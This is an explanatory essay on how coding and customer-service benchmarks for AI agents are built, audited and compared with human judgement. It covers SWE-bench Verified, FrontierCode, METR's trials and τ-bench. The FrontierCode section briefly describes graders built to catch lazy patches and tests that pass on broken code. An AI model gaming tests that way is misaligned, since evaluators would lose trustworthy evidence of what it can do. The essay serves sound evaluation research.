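Many open-source projects keep their code and its history in a repository on the website GitHub. Anyone who finds a bug or wants a new feature can describe it in an "issue". A programmer with a solution submits a pull request. This contains a patch (the proposed code changes) and often tests, which are short programs that check whether the code behaves as intended. The project's maintainers review the request, may ask for changes, and merge it into the main code once they are satisfied.

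Jimenez and colleagues, who published SWE-bench in 2023, collected resolved issues and the matching pull requests from 12 Python projects. As OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains, the model receives the issue text and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. After the model edits the files, the grader runs two groups of tests. The first group fails on the old code and passes on the programmer's repaired version, so it checks whether the problem is gone. The second group passes on both versions, so it checks that the patch has not broken anything else. A patch succeeds only if it passes every test in both groups.

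This makes grading easy and repeatable, but the programmer wrote the tests to check one particular fix, sometimes after a discussion that the model cannot read. One issue in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, is about a function that ignores a setting called "copy". To pass the hidden test, the function must warn users that the setting is obsolete, in the exact words that the programmers agreed on while discussing the pull request. The issue does not mention a warning, so a model could do everything described in the issue and still fail.

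### What 93 developers checked in 2024

OpenAI suspected that many items were unfair in this way, so it recruited 93 developers experienced in Python to examine 1,699 randomly chosen items. The developers first had to pass a test based on 50 items that OpenAI's engineers had labelled. They had time to get to know the code of the 12 projects but were not necessarily experts in it.

Three developers labelled each item separately. They judged whether the issue was too vague and whether the tests would reject valid solutions, both on a scale from 0 (no problem) to 3 (severe). They also estimated how long the fix would take a developer and noted any other serious faults. OpenAI counted only the most severe label, so a single 2 or 3 removed the item. At least one developer objected to the description in 38.3% of items and to the tests in 61.1%. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of all items. From the remaining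 540 or so, it took as many long tasks as it could and chose the rest at random to make up the 500 items of SWE-bench Verified.

GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original SWE-bench to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Scores also rose among items of similar estimated difficulty, which suggests that the developers had mostly removed impossible items rather than simply making the suite easier.

Their work also changed the mix of cases, however. They had estimated that about 22% of the original items would take at least an hour. In Verified, only 45 of the 500 items (9%) do, although OpenAI kept all the long ones it could. On these figures, about one in eight long items passed the check, compared with more than one in three shorter ones. The check also removed vague issues, which maintainers still have to deal with. Curation therefore made the suite a better measure of whether a model can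 fix a clearly described bug, but a less complete sample of the work maintainers face.

### The 2026 audit

SWE-bench Verified scores became a standard part of announcements of new models. By February 2026 the top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the items were to blame for the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 items that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each item, and a further team rechecked every fault the engineers reported.

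The auditors found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 items. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution need not have. In one item from pylint, a program that checks Python code, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the issue never mentions, so a patch that solves the problem but gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. For example, one pull request for the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three issues, and the tests checked all three, but the model received the text of only one. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

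OpenAI's auditors found faults in 82 items of SWE-bench Verified, which is 59.4% of the 138 they examined and 16.4% of the full 500. They examined only items that o3 kept failing, where unfair tests should turn up. The other 362 probably contain few tests that reject correct solutions, because o3 passed them consistently. They could contain tests so lax that they accept bad patches, which an audit of failures would not find. Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of items were flawed, reasoning that maintainers had merged every fix and three people had checked every item. If OpenAI's auditors are right, that estimate was too low.

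The first check was a serious effort, but 82 faulty items still got through. Each item had fewer reviewers in 2024, and some of them were new to the code. They also passed items labelled 1, meaning a minor problem. Most importantly, a test that is too narrow is hard to spot when read next to the fix it was written for, because the two match perfectly. The reviewer has to imagine a different correct solution and notice that it would fail, whereas strong models produce many such solutions.

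Better models also make faulty items easier to find. If F is the number of faulty items and H the number of fair items that a model still can't solve, the share of its failures that come from faulty items is

F / (F + H)

As models improve, H shrinks while F stays the same. GPT-4o failed about 334 of the 500 items in 2024, so even if it failed all 82 faulty items, they would have made up only about a quarter of its failures. The same 82 items made up well over half of the 138 that o3 found hard. The check was therefore good enough for the models of 2024, but not for interpreting the difference between scores of 75% and 81% in 2026.

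### When models have seen the answers

If the 82 items were impossible to solve fairly, the highest fair score would be 83.6%. Yet OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that OpenAI staff considered almost impossible, equal to 6.2 percentage points on the whole suite. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests require a new parameter, "edit_only", that the issue does not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that this parameter appeared around Django 4.1. This information evidently came from release notes or similar material in its training data.

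Researchers call it contamination when a developer trains a model on test items or their solutions, often unintentionally. SWE-bench is especially exposed because its issues and fixes were public before they became a test. To measure the extent of the problem, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every item, with up to 15 turns to find a prompt that revealed contamination. GPT-5 had the correct patch, and another model checked that its prompts did not disclose too much. Each of the three tested models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some items. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the old code word for word.

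The exercise shows that models from three companies had seen some of the items. It does not show how many percentage points this added to each model's score, and a model may remember a fix it would have found anyway. OpenAI also found evidence that models did better on problems they had seen, particularly where the description left out something that the tests required. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

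Expert review could not have prevented this. Reviewers can establish that a description is clear and a test is fair, and both facts remain true for years. But whether a model has seen an item depends on the model, so a suite that was sound for one generation of models can be compromised for the next even if its items stay the same.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer suite with longer tasks, in place of Verified, but later withdrew the recommendation. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of these tasks as suspicious. Of those flagged, AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 to be broken, and human engineers, five per task, judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI reports these counts as shares of all 731 tasks, 27.4% and 34.1%.

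Some of those faults inflate the models' scores, because tests that check too little let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers cited this fault most often in 9.4% of the suite, while the agents found it in only 4.1%. Correcting a benchmark's tasks can therefore raise or lower its scores. OpenAI now favours tasks that experienced developers write specifically for testing, because pull requests were never meant for that purpose.

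### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

Maintainers expect more from a contribution than passing tests, even when the tests are perfect. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, asked four active maintainers whether they would merge patches that five models had written for SWE-bench Verified. Two of them maintained scikit-learn, one the documentation tool Sphinx and one the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI patches on GitHub, covering 95 issues, without being told who or what had written each one. All of the patches in the main analysis had passed the hidden tests.

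Reviewers can be inconsistent or unusually strict, so METR also mixed in 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, perhaps because they had different tastes from their predecessors or applied newer standards. METR therefore divided every model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose patches the maintainers would merge for 34% of the issues gets an adjusted score of 50%.

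After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated grader's. METR concludes that about half of the patches that pass the tests would not be merged. Without the adjustment, the average gap is 34.9 points. The adjusted figure is fairer if the reviewers were too strict with AI and human work in the same proportion, which is plausible but hard to verify. Some maintainers may have recognised the human patches as code already in their project, which would have made the 68% too high and the models' adjusted scores too low.

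The maintainers could reject a patch because it failed to solve the problem, broke other code, or was of poor quality, for instance because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. They used all three reasons. A rejection for the first reason means that the hidden tests missed a plain failure. Claude 4 Opus passed more tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of the additional patches failed on quality, so its acceptance rate was hardly higher. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's improvement came mainly from better code. GPT-5 was considerably weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

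The size of the gap also depended on the project. It was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Each project had one or two reviewers, so the differences could come from the reviewers as much as from the code. Either way, a company can't work out its own acceptance rate by subtracting 24 points from a benchmark score.

METR assumed that the maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. In a small check on 27 issues, the maintainers accepted a failed patch for only one, though the sample is too small to rule out a rate several times as high. This result is compatible with OpenAI's finding that many tests reject correct work, because most patches that fail are wrong, whether or not the test is also unfair.

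METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, since nobody had asked the models to write any, and this favoured the models. But the models were at a disadvantage in having one attempt each, while human contributors normally revise their work after a review. Many objections to style would probably disappear after one round of comments or with better instructions. METR therefore does not treat the result as a limit on what the models can do. The newest model tested dates from September 2025, and later models may well write code that maintainers like better.

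METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and smaller study, covered larger changes and applied stricter rules. The human fixes averaged over 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the later study, and the reviewers, unlike those in the later study, counted a patch without tests as incomplete. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two big projects and passed the hidden tests in 38% of runs. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the patches and found none fit to merge as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed all the hidden tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own and three had faulty documentation. The reviewers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish such a patch, for tasks that had taken the original programmers 1.3 hours on average. The reviewers were not maintainers of the projects, so their estimates are rough.

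As with GDPval, the time saved also depends on the cost of checking, which only an experiment with people at work can measure.

### Two trials with experienced developers

METR ran such an experiment in the first half of 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, had 16 developers list real issues from projects on which they had worked for five years on average. A simulated coin flip decided for each issue whether the developer could use AI. Those who could were free to choose any tool, or none, and mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers finished each task to their project's usual standard and reported the time it took, including any changes after review. The outcome was

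S = (expected time with AI allowed) / (expected time with AI forbidden) − 1

so a negative value means that AI saved time. Before starting, the developers forecast a value of −24%. Over 246 tasks, the result was +19%, meaning that they took longer with AI. The confidence interval ran from +2% to +39%. Afterwards they still believed that AI had saved them 20%.

The METR developers took longer with AI, even though models of that period could already resolve 40% to 52% of the items in SWE-bench Verified. A manager who used those scores to forecast time savings would have wrongly predicted that AI would speed these developers up. Earlier experiments with invented programming tasks had also suggested that AI saves time. In one that Becker and colleagues cite, developers who wrote a very basic web server were 56% faster with AI. Such a task needs no knowledge of an existing project, and the models'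 training data probably included many similar programs. The METR developers knew their own code extremely well and had to meet high standards, both of which leave less for a model to contribute. Becker and colleagues did not claim that the result would hold for other settings or for later models.

A second trial began in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first. METR (2026) reports a change in time of −18% for the returning developers (interval −38% to +9%) and −4% for the new ones (interval −15% to +9%). Both estimates suggest a saving, but both intervals include zero.

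METR itself considers these numbers unreliable, because the most enthusiastic users of AI had begun to avoid the experiment. Some developers declined to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. One avoided issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged participation too.

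This effect can be strong. For example, a developer might have ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. If AI shortens six of them to 1.9 hours each and the other four to half an hour each, the total falls from 20 hours to 13.4, a saving of 33%. If the developer submits only the six tasks that AI barely helps with, the trial measures a saving of 5%. Random assignment doesn't correct this, because it happens after the developer has chosen which tasks to submit.

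The first trial had some of the same problems. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls not wanting to risk being assigned the "no AI" condition on tasks that seemed important or daunting, and leaving out large, open-ended work that was hard to describe neatly. The 19% slowdown may therefore have been an overestimate for these developers' work as a whole, even at the time.

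METR thinks the true saving in the second trial is probably larger than the measured one, but has little evidence of how much larger. An outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimates a saving of about 20% after adjusting for missing tasks and developers. Its author deliberately chose assumptions that favour a high figure and does not offer it as a best guess. Timing tasks had also become harder, because developers often do something else while an agent runs. By early 2026 the field evidence had moved from a slowdown towards a speedup, but the spread of AI had made the old method of measuring the effect much less reliable.

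### FrontierCode and the standard of a mergeable patch

Asking maintainers to read every patch is slow, so Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, tried to build the maintainers' judgement into an automated test. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks from the projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The model receives a short request and the project's general rules for tests and style.

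Each task has a rubric with two kinds of criteria. Blockers are faults that would make the maintainer refuse the patch, such as a wrong result or changes to unrelated files. The other criteria cover matters like readability that would not stop a merge. A patch with any blocker scores zero. Any other patch receives a weighted share of the points on the whole rubric.

Several of the grading methods address faults that the audits and METR's reviewers had found:

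- If a patch uses other function names than the reference solution, a language model adapts the hidden tests to fit. The pylint item would no longer fail a good patch over a name.
- The grader runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code. They must fail there, since a test that passes on broken code has not detected the problem.
- Automatic limits on the files and lines that a patch may change catch needless rewriting.
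- A language model reviews the style and design of the code against the maintainer's written criteria.

The task writers also try to get lazy solutions past their own rubrics, then write valid but unusual ones to see whether the rubric wrongly rejects them. The 2024 check of SWE-bench lacked this effort to imagine possible solutions. Cognition keeps the tasks private so that developers cannot train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from auditing them as they did SWE-bench.

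The blockers can be very strict. In one task the model has to route all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of each long warning and printed the rest directly. Users would see no difference, but the patch fails because the two parts of a message could end up in different places if someone later changed the function. Many maintainers would ask for a correction here, but in a live project that might take one comment and two minutes, whereas the benchmark gives the patch no credit.

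FrontierCode 2.0, from October 2026, keeps most of this method and makes the tasks larger. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the reference solutions change 89% more lines than those of version 1.1, and the tasks have 43% more blockers. The new version also puts new weight on thoroughness, meaning doing what a competent colleague would infer without being told. If a request mentions a bug in one place and the same bug exists in parallel code, the agent should fix both. FrontierCode thus brings back some vague requests, which SWE-bench Verified had removed because they were unfair to grade, and has maintainers decide what a good contributor could reasonably work out from the code.

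The change in difficulty lowered some models' scores far more than others'. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% on version 1.1 to 45.5%, and GPT-6 Astra from 53.3% to 42.8%. Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. A buyer who saw only the older results would have thought the three models fairly close. In November Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest score in the comparison it published with the model.

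The 49.1% is an average score, not the share of the model's patches that maintainers would merge. The share that clears every blocker must be at least as high as this average, because a patch can clear them all and still lose points for style. The score also depends heavily on which tasks the builders select. In the first version, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50.

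Lu and colleagues say their grading makes 81% fewer errors than SWE-Bench Pro's. This figure comes from an analysis of agents' attempts, so it supports the quality of the rubrics but doesn't test whether they predict real merge decisions. METR's 68% suggests a limit on how well any rubric could predict those decisions, since maintainers don't fully agree with one another about code their own projects have accepted. Cognition also sells a coding agent, so it has an interest in how such agents' work is judged, though its leaderboard puts other companies' models at the top.

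The agent still works alone. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes the previous version as pairing one repository with one issue in each task, which the agent solves in a sealed-off copy of the project. The agent does not choose which issue matters most, answer a reviewer's comments or maintain the code a year later. Open-source projects also suit an agent that works alone unusually well. METR judged the issues in its 2025 study to be solvable without private knowledge, because the projects' developers discuss everything in public and document it well. In many companies, the reason for an odd piece of code is in an old email or known only to the person who wrote it.

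## τ-bench: simulated customers compared with people

Unlike the coding agents in SWE-bench and FrontierCode, a customer-service agent has to get information from a customer, who may give it late, wrongly or not at all. Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, released τ-bench in June 2024 to test this with a simulated customer. The tasks and grading stay the same whoever plays the customer, so researchers can replace the simulator with a person and see how much the result changes. Two groups published such comparisons in early 2026.

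### How a task works

The original τ-bench has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The simulated customer receives instructions, hidden from the agent, about who the customer is and what they want. The agent has a written company policy and tools for reading and changing a database of invented orders or reservations. The two models exchange messages until the customer ends the conversation. A program then checks whether the database matches the one the correct actions would have produced. If the customer was supposed to learn something, such as the size of a refund, the program also searches the agent's messages for it.

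*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a retail task about a customer exchanging two items from a delivered order. The customer wants to swap a mechanical keyboard for a similar one with clicky switches, and a smart thermostat for one that works with Google Home instead of Apple HomeKit. If the shop has no full-size clicky keyboard with an RGB backlight, the customer would rather exchange only the thermostat.

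The customer first gives an email address, which the agent uses to find the account. The agent then has to find the order, look up the available versions of both products and record the exchange. If the only clicky keyboard in stock has no backlight, the correct database shows only the thermostat exchange. An agent that also exchanges the keyboard fails the whole task, even if the customer forgot the instructions and agreed to the swap.

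This grading takes few resources and is consistent, but it depends on a correct answer key and clear instructions. *SABER* (2025) reports contradictory booking policies in the airline tasks, and retail customers who ask to pay "with the credit card" when they have several on file. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* describes a customer who wants to cancel two flight reservations and know the total cost of the other upcoming flights, which were $402 and $306. The agent made every change correctly and answered $708, but was marked as failing because the key listed $1,628, which included reservations the customer had asked to cancel.

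A failed run can therefore result from a faulty task rather than a mistake by the agent. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) compares several ways of finding the faulty airline tasks, including two manual reviews and checks by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models received the transcript, policy and answer key for each failed run and judged whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, a later version of the benchmark, corrects many tasks using audits by Amazon and suggestions from Anthropic. Both comparisons with people used the tasks without these corrections.

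### One agent, different simulators

Seshadri and colleagues first kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. On all 115 retail tasks, the agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. These are averages of three runs, with standard deviations of up to 3.5 points, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The gap of almost nine points between the two Claude models is less likely to be due to chance. Sonnet 4.5 might be a more capable customer, or its training data might have included the tasks.

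The range was even wider for a newer agent. Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, tested GPT-5.5 with seven different simulators on 375 tasks from later versions of the benchmark, which also cover telecoms and banking. The agent's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% depending on the simulator, and from 58.8% to 88.6% on the retail tasks alone. A company that compares two agents using a different simulator for each could easily mistake a difference between the simulators for a difference between the agents.

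Jain and Sandhu also tested whether the simulators kept to their instructions. These tell the simulator to wait until the agent asks before giving information, to invent nothing, and to continue until the goal is met. For each task, a language model turned the instructions into several criteria, 5.7 on average. A conversation with m criteria gets the score

f = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ

where each c is 1 if the simulator met the criterion and 0 if it did not. One broken instruction therefore makes the whole product zero. A simulator's fidelity score is the share of its conversations with f = 1. The scores ranged from 59.9% for GPT-5.4-mini to 86.4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

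The simulator broke at least one instruction in 24.4% of the conversations in which the agent succeeded. Most often, it gave information too early. For example, one simulated telecoms customer opened the conversation with a name and phone number. The agent's success rate was about 4 percentage points lower on average when the simulator disclosed information early, and about 52 points lower when it strayed from its goal, which happened much less often.

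Early disclosure still changes what the test measures. In successful conversations, the agent asked fewer questions and made about one fewer tool call when the simulated customer volunteered too much information. The simulator had done some of the agent's work, but the score did not reflect this.

The fidelity scores may be somewhat too high. In the telecoms tasks, a program checked whether the simulated customer had performed the required actions on a simulated phone. It found 54 conversations with a missing action, and the language model grading the conversations had passed 23 of them on every criterion. Jain and Sandhu also ran each task only once per simulator. They stress that the score measures how closely a simulator follows its script, not how closely it resembles a person. A simulator could score 100% and still be much easier to deal with than a real customer.

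### The same agent with people from four countries

For their study with people, Seshadri and colleagues recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. GPT-4o was again the agent. Because people are slower and more expensive than simulators, they used only 18 of the retail tasks. To get a range of difficulty, they ran each retail task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, sorted the tasks into six levels by number of successes, from zero to five, and took three from each level. Each participant attempted four tasks.

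With US participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time on the 18 tasks, about 5 points below its 50% success rate with simulated customers on the same tasks. The 50% is the average for a set with three tasks at each simulated success rate of 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. The higher rates of 67.0% to 75.9% with simulators cover all 115 retail tasks, so they are not directly comparable with the 45.2%.

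The agent's success rate differed greatly between two groups of Americans, which the average does not show. It was 50.6% with white participants who mostly spoke Standard American English and 39.4% with Black participants who mostly spoke African American Vernacular English. The simulator's 50% was therefore a good estimate for the first group but about 11 points too high for the second. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second figure comes from only 22 people.

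The difference between the dialect groups remained statistically significant after the researchers allowed for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The two groups also differed in race, so the wording of the messages may not have caused the gap. Success rates with young adults in the other three countries were between 43.5% and 46.2%, and the differences between countries were not significant.

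### Calibration error, and how much of it is chance

A small average difference can hide large errors in opposite directions. To detect these, Seshadri and colleagues used a calibration error:

E = Σᵢ wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the agent's success rate with people at difficulty level i, sᵢ is its success rate with the simulator, and wᵢ is the share of human attempts at that level. Taking the absolute value prevents an overestimate at one level from cancelling an underestimate at another. The error was 15.1 points for US participants.

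The agent's success rates with simulated customers and with people differed most on tasks where its simulated success rate was 0% or 60%. On tasks where it had never succeeded with the simulator, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people, a gap of 21.0 points. Weighted equally, the two gaps average 25.9 points. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulated customers make the hardest tasks look too hard and moderately difficult ones look too easy.

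Some of this pattern would appear even if people and simulators behaved identically, because the same five runs both determined a task's level and served as its simulated success rate, and five runs are few. A task that the agent solves 30% of the time has a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of failing all five runs and being placed in the 0% group. If the researchers had run the simulator again, that group's success rate could only have stayed at zero or risen. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by less extreme ones, and it probably explains part of the 30.8 points.

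Regression to the mean explains the other gap less well. The agent averaged about 68% over all the retail tasks, so a second set of runs should on average move the 60% group slightly up, but with people it fell to 39.0%. Chance may explain the drop. The group has three tasks and 15 simulated runs, so the 60% has a standard error of about 13 points (√(0.6 × 0.4 / 15) ≈ 0.13). A gap of 21 points is not extraordinary given that error, especially as it is one of the two largest of six gaps.

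The researchers reran the 18 tasks with a simulator told to be less polite, and 11 tasks moved to a different level. They took this as evidence that difficulty depends on how the simulated customer behaves. But a task with a true success rate of 40% has only a 35% chance of producing exactly two successes in five runs. Even if the original runs had measured every task's true rate perfectly, chance alone would have moved seven or eight of the 18.

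A better test would use one set of runs to sort the tasks and a fresh set to calculate the simulated success rate. Removing faulty tasks would also help. If an instruction is ambiguous, a simulator may misread it every time, while some people read it as intended. People would then do better on the "hardest" tasks for a reason that has little to do with customer service.

### 451 people and 31 simulators

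Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, which first appeared in March 2026. They had 451 people in the United States play the customers across all 165 retail and airline tasks, with three different people attempting each task. They also had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent was GPT-5.2.

The researchers combined six comparisons into an index from 0 to 100. Four concern the customer's behaviour: style, how much information the customer gives, requests for clarification, and reactions when something goes wrong. The fifth is a calibration error like Seshadri and colleagues', and the sixth compares ratings of the agent. Each behaviour score is an average over several measurements, and each measurement is scored as

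D = 100 × 2 × min(m, h) / (m + h)

where m is the simulator's value and h the human one. For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages contained a polite expression, compared with 15.3% of people's. That gives 100 × 2 × 15.3 / 64.3, or about 48.

DeepSeek-V3.1 was the most human-like simulator, with an index of 76.0. Zhou and colleagues got an index of 92.7 when they compared groups of people with one another in the same way. In one retail task, a person trying to return an air purifier answered a request for identification with only a name and postcode. GPT-4o answered in full sentences and later thanked the agent. It finished in three turns, while the person needed eight. Other simulators put names, email addresses and order numbers into a single message. When the agent made a mistake, people tended to become curt, while the simulators often apologised and suggested something else.

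The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks when people played the customers. It did better when most of the general-purpose models played them, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable model. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" and attribute it to simulators that volunteer information and stay cooperative. Jain and Sandhu later found that early disclosure made little difference to their agent's success, which raises some doubt that volunteering information explains the gap. Cooperation may matter more, or people may make more mistakes in following the script.

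Simulators also rated the agent more favourably than people did. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations that participants had just had, its average score for how human-like the agent seemed was 1.11 points higher than theirs on a three-point scale. It also gave higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again, but slightly lower ratings for whether the task had been completed.

The participants disagreed even more with the database check. They considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench marked as failures, and they judged 33% of its successes to be failures or only partial successes. Either verdict can be wrong, because a participant may be satisfied with a refund that the policy forbids, and the check may reject an acceptable solution that isn't in its answer key. A company would need to know about both policy violations and unhappy customers, but a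 single pass-or-fail result does not distinguish between them.

### Where the studies agree and differ

Both studies found that simulated customers are much more polite than people and that the agent tends to succeed more often with simulated customers. Zhou and colleagues describe simulators as too wordy, while Seshadri and colleagues found about the same number of words per message for simulators and people. These results are compatible because some long messages can raise people's average despite their many short ones. In Zhou and colleagues' study, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's.

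The size of the mismatch in outcomes is less certain. Seshadri and colleagues report a calibration error of 15.1 points for GPT-4o as the customer. In Zhou and colleagues' larger study, the same simulator had an error of 9.6 points, while the error between two groups of people was 8.1. GPT-4o therefore predicted the agent's success almost as well as a different group of people would have, despite its unnatural style. The larger study also defined difficulty by the average over all the simulators, which is less noisy than five runs. But it used a different agent, more tasks and only US participants, so subtracting 8.1 from 15.1 would not give the true error of the smaller study.

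Zhou and colleagues also removed conversations in which a GPT-5 judge thought the participant had played the role badly or answered the survey carelessly. This is reasonable, but in a check of 51 conversations, the judge rejected six of the 40 that one of the researchers had found acceptable. If the filter removed people who were merely confused or uncooperative, the remaining participants were easier to serve than the full group.

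To make a simulator less polite and forthcoming, and so more like a person, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration. Over 50 tasks, the model was less polite, as intended, but expressed too much uncertainty. Its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, reached a similar conclusion using 483 of the human conversations from Zhou and colleagues' study. They compared an ordinary simulator with several that had more realistic personalities. One method, PPol, made GPT-5.4 Mini much harder to distinguish from a person. But the agent's success rate with PPol differed from its rate with people by 22 points, compared with 9 points for the ordinary simulator. Kantharuban and Mueller's own method narrowed the gap when the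 underlying model was Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite but widened it when the model was Llama 3.1 8B. A simulator can sound human without predicting how an agent will do with people, so testers have to check the two separately.

### Customers who also have to act

In the original tasks, the customer only talks. Someone who calls about a broken phone connection also has to find and change settings on the phone, and the agent has to explain how. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added 114 telecoms tasks of this kind, in which the simulated customer has a simulated phone with tools such as a switch for airplane mode.

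The researchers also ran the tasks without a customer, giving the agent a written summary of the problem and direct control of the phone. When the agent had to guide a customer instead, GPT-4.1's success rate fell by 18 percentage points and o4-mini's by 25. The underlying faults were the same in both versions, so the drop measures the difficulty of working through another person. This is close to the experiment that *Harder Than the Task* recommends, in which only one condition changes at a time. These drops apply to models from 2025. In Jain and Sandhu's tests, GPT-5.5 scored between 83% and 97% on the telecoms tasks with a customer present.

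The phone also made the simulated customer more reliable, because it limits what the customer can do and see. Reviewers found simulator errors in 47% of airline conversations and 40% of retail ones, but only 16% of telecoms ones. Most of the errors did not stop the agent from completing the task. The tasks also seem sound. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) lists no major flaws and five minor ones among the 114 tasks. A program had assembled the tasks from small, known faults and checked that the intended solution worked, which makes a wrong answer key less likely.

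This reliability makes the simulated customers somewhat less realistic, because real callers press the wrong button or describe the screen incorrectly. Barres and colleagues did give some customers the difficult personality of a 64-year-old retired librarian who finds technology overwhelming, and agents tended to do worse with them than with a patient office administrator. They acknowledge that the benchmark does not explicitly model the gap in knowledge between an expert and a novice.

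Sierra later added sound, another feature of real calls, to its tests. In quiet conditions, voice agents from three companies completed 31% to 51% of the tasks. With background noise, accents, poor connections and interruptions, they completed 26% to 38%. An agent that misheard a letter in a name or email address often could not identify the customer, and so could not complete the rest of the task.

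### Role-players and real customers

The people in both comparison studies were paid to play customers, with goals set by the researchers rather than problems of their own. The comparisons therefore measure only the effect of replacing a person with a language model. Both studies kept the invented shop, the scripted goals and the answer key, so the 45.2% and 63.6% are not success rates from deployment.

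The script also affects what counts as a failure. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulators and 45 with people, and blamed the user alone for 40.0% and 62.2% of them respectively. In the test, a participant who accepts a keyboard without a backlight has made a mistake, but a real customer who does the same may have changed their mind, and the shop would record a successful exchange. Some of the failures with role-players would therefore not be failures in a real shop. However, real customers can be angrier and less patient than people who are paid to finish a task.

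Real customers can also give up. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that a τ-bench customer is meant to end the conversation only when its goal is satisfied, so its willingness is fixed in advance. The study compared simulated customers with records of real purchases and found that the distortion was concentrated among people who did not buy. A shop would learn little from a simulator whose customers always stay about how many customers an agent will lose.

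The digital bank Nubank has compared simulated customers with its real ones in Brazil. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 real conversations with each of four deployed versions of an agent that handled card deliveries, and generated 250 simulated conversations for each version. A language model graded both sets for faults such as failing to reissue a card. The versions' simulated and real scores were highly correlated, but four versions are few for a correlation. Relying on that one model also means that any kind of fault it misses would affect both sets of scores.

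Nubank then used simulation to decide which changes to try on customers. It tested different models and settings in more than 16,000 simulated conversations and compared the selected model with the existing one in a live trial. The share of customers who completed their business without asking for a human rose by 8.82 percentage points, with no significant change in customer satisfaction. In an earlier live trial, an agent developed with the help of simulation had raised satisfaction by 36.69 points on a scale from −100 to 100. That agent also handled a wider range of requests than the one it replaced, so simulation may account for only part of the increase.

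These trials are much better evidence for an employer than a τ-bench score, because the customers had real cards and could ask for a human. They support using simulation to choose candidates for a live test, a less demanding use than predicting an exact success rate. Two of the 16 authors work for Guardrails AI, which makes the simulator. The trials cannot show how many good candidates the simulator rejected, because those were never tested on customers.

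## Workplace tests: invented companies and records of real work

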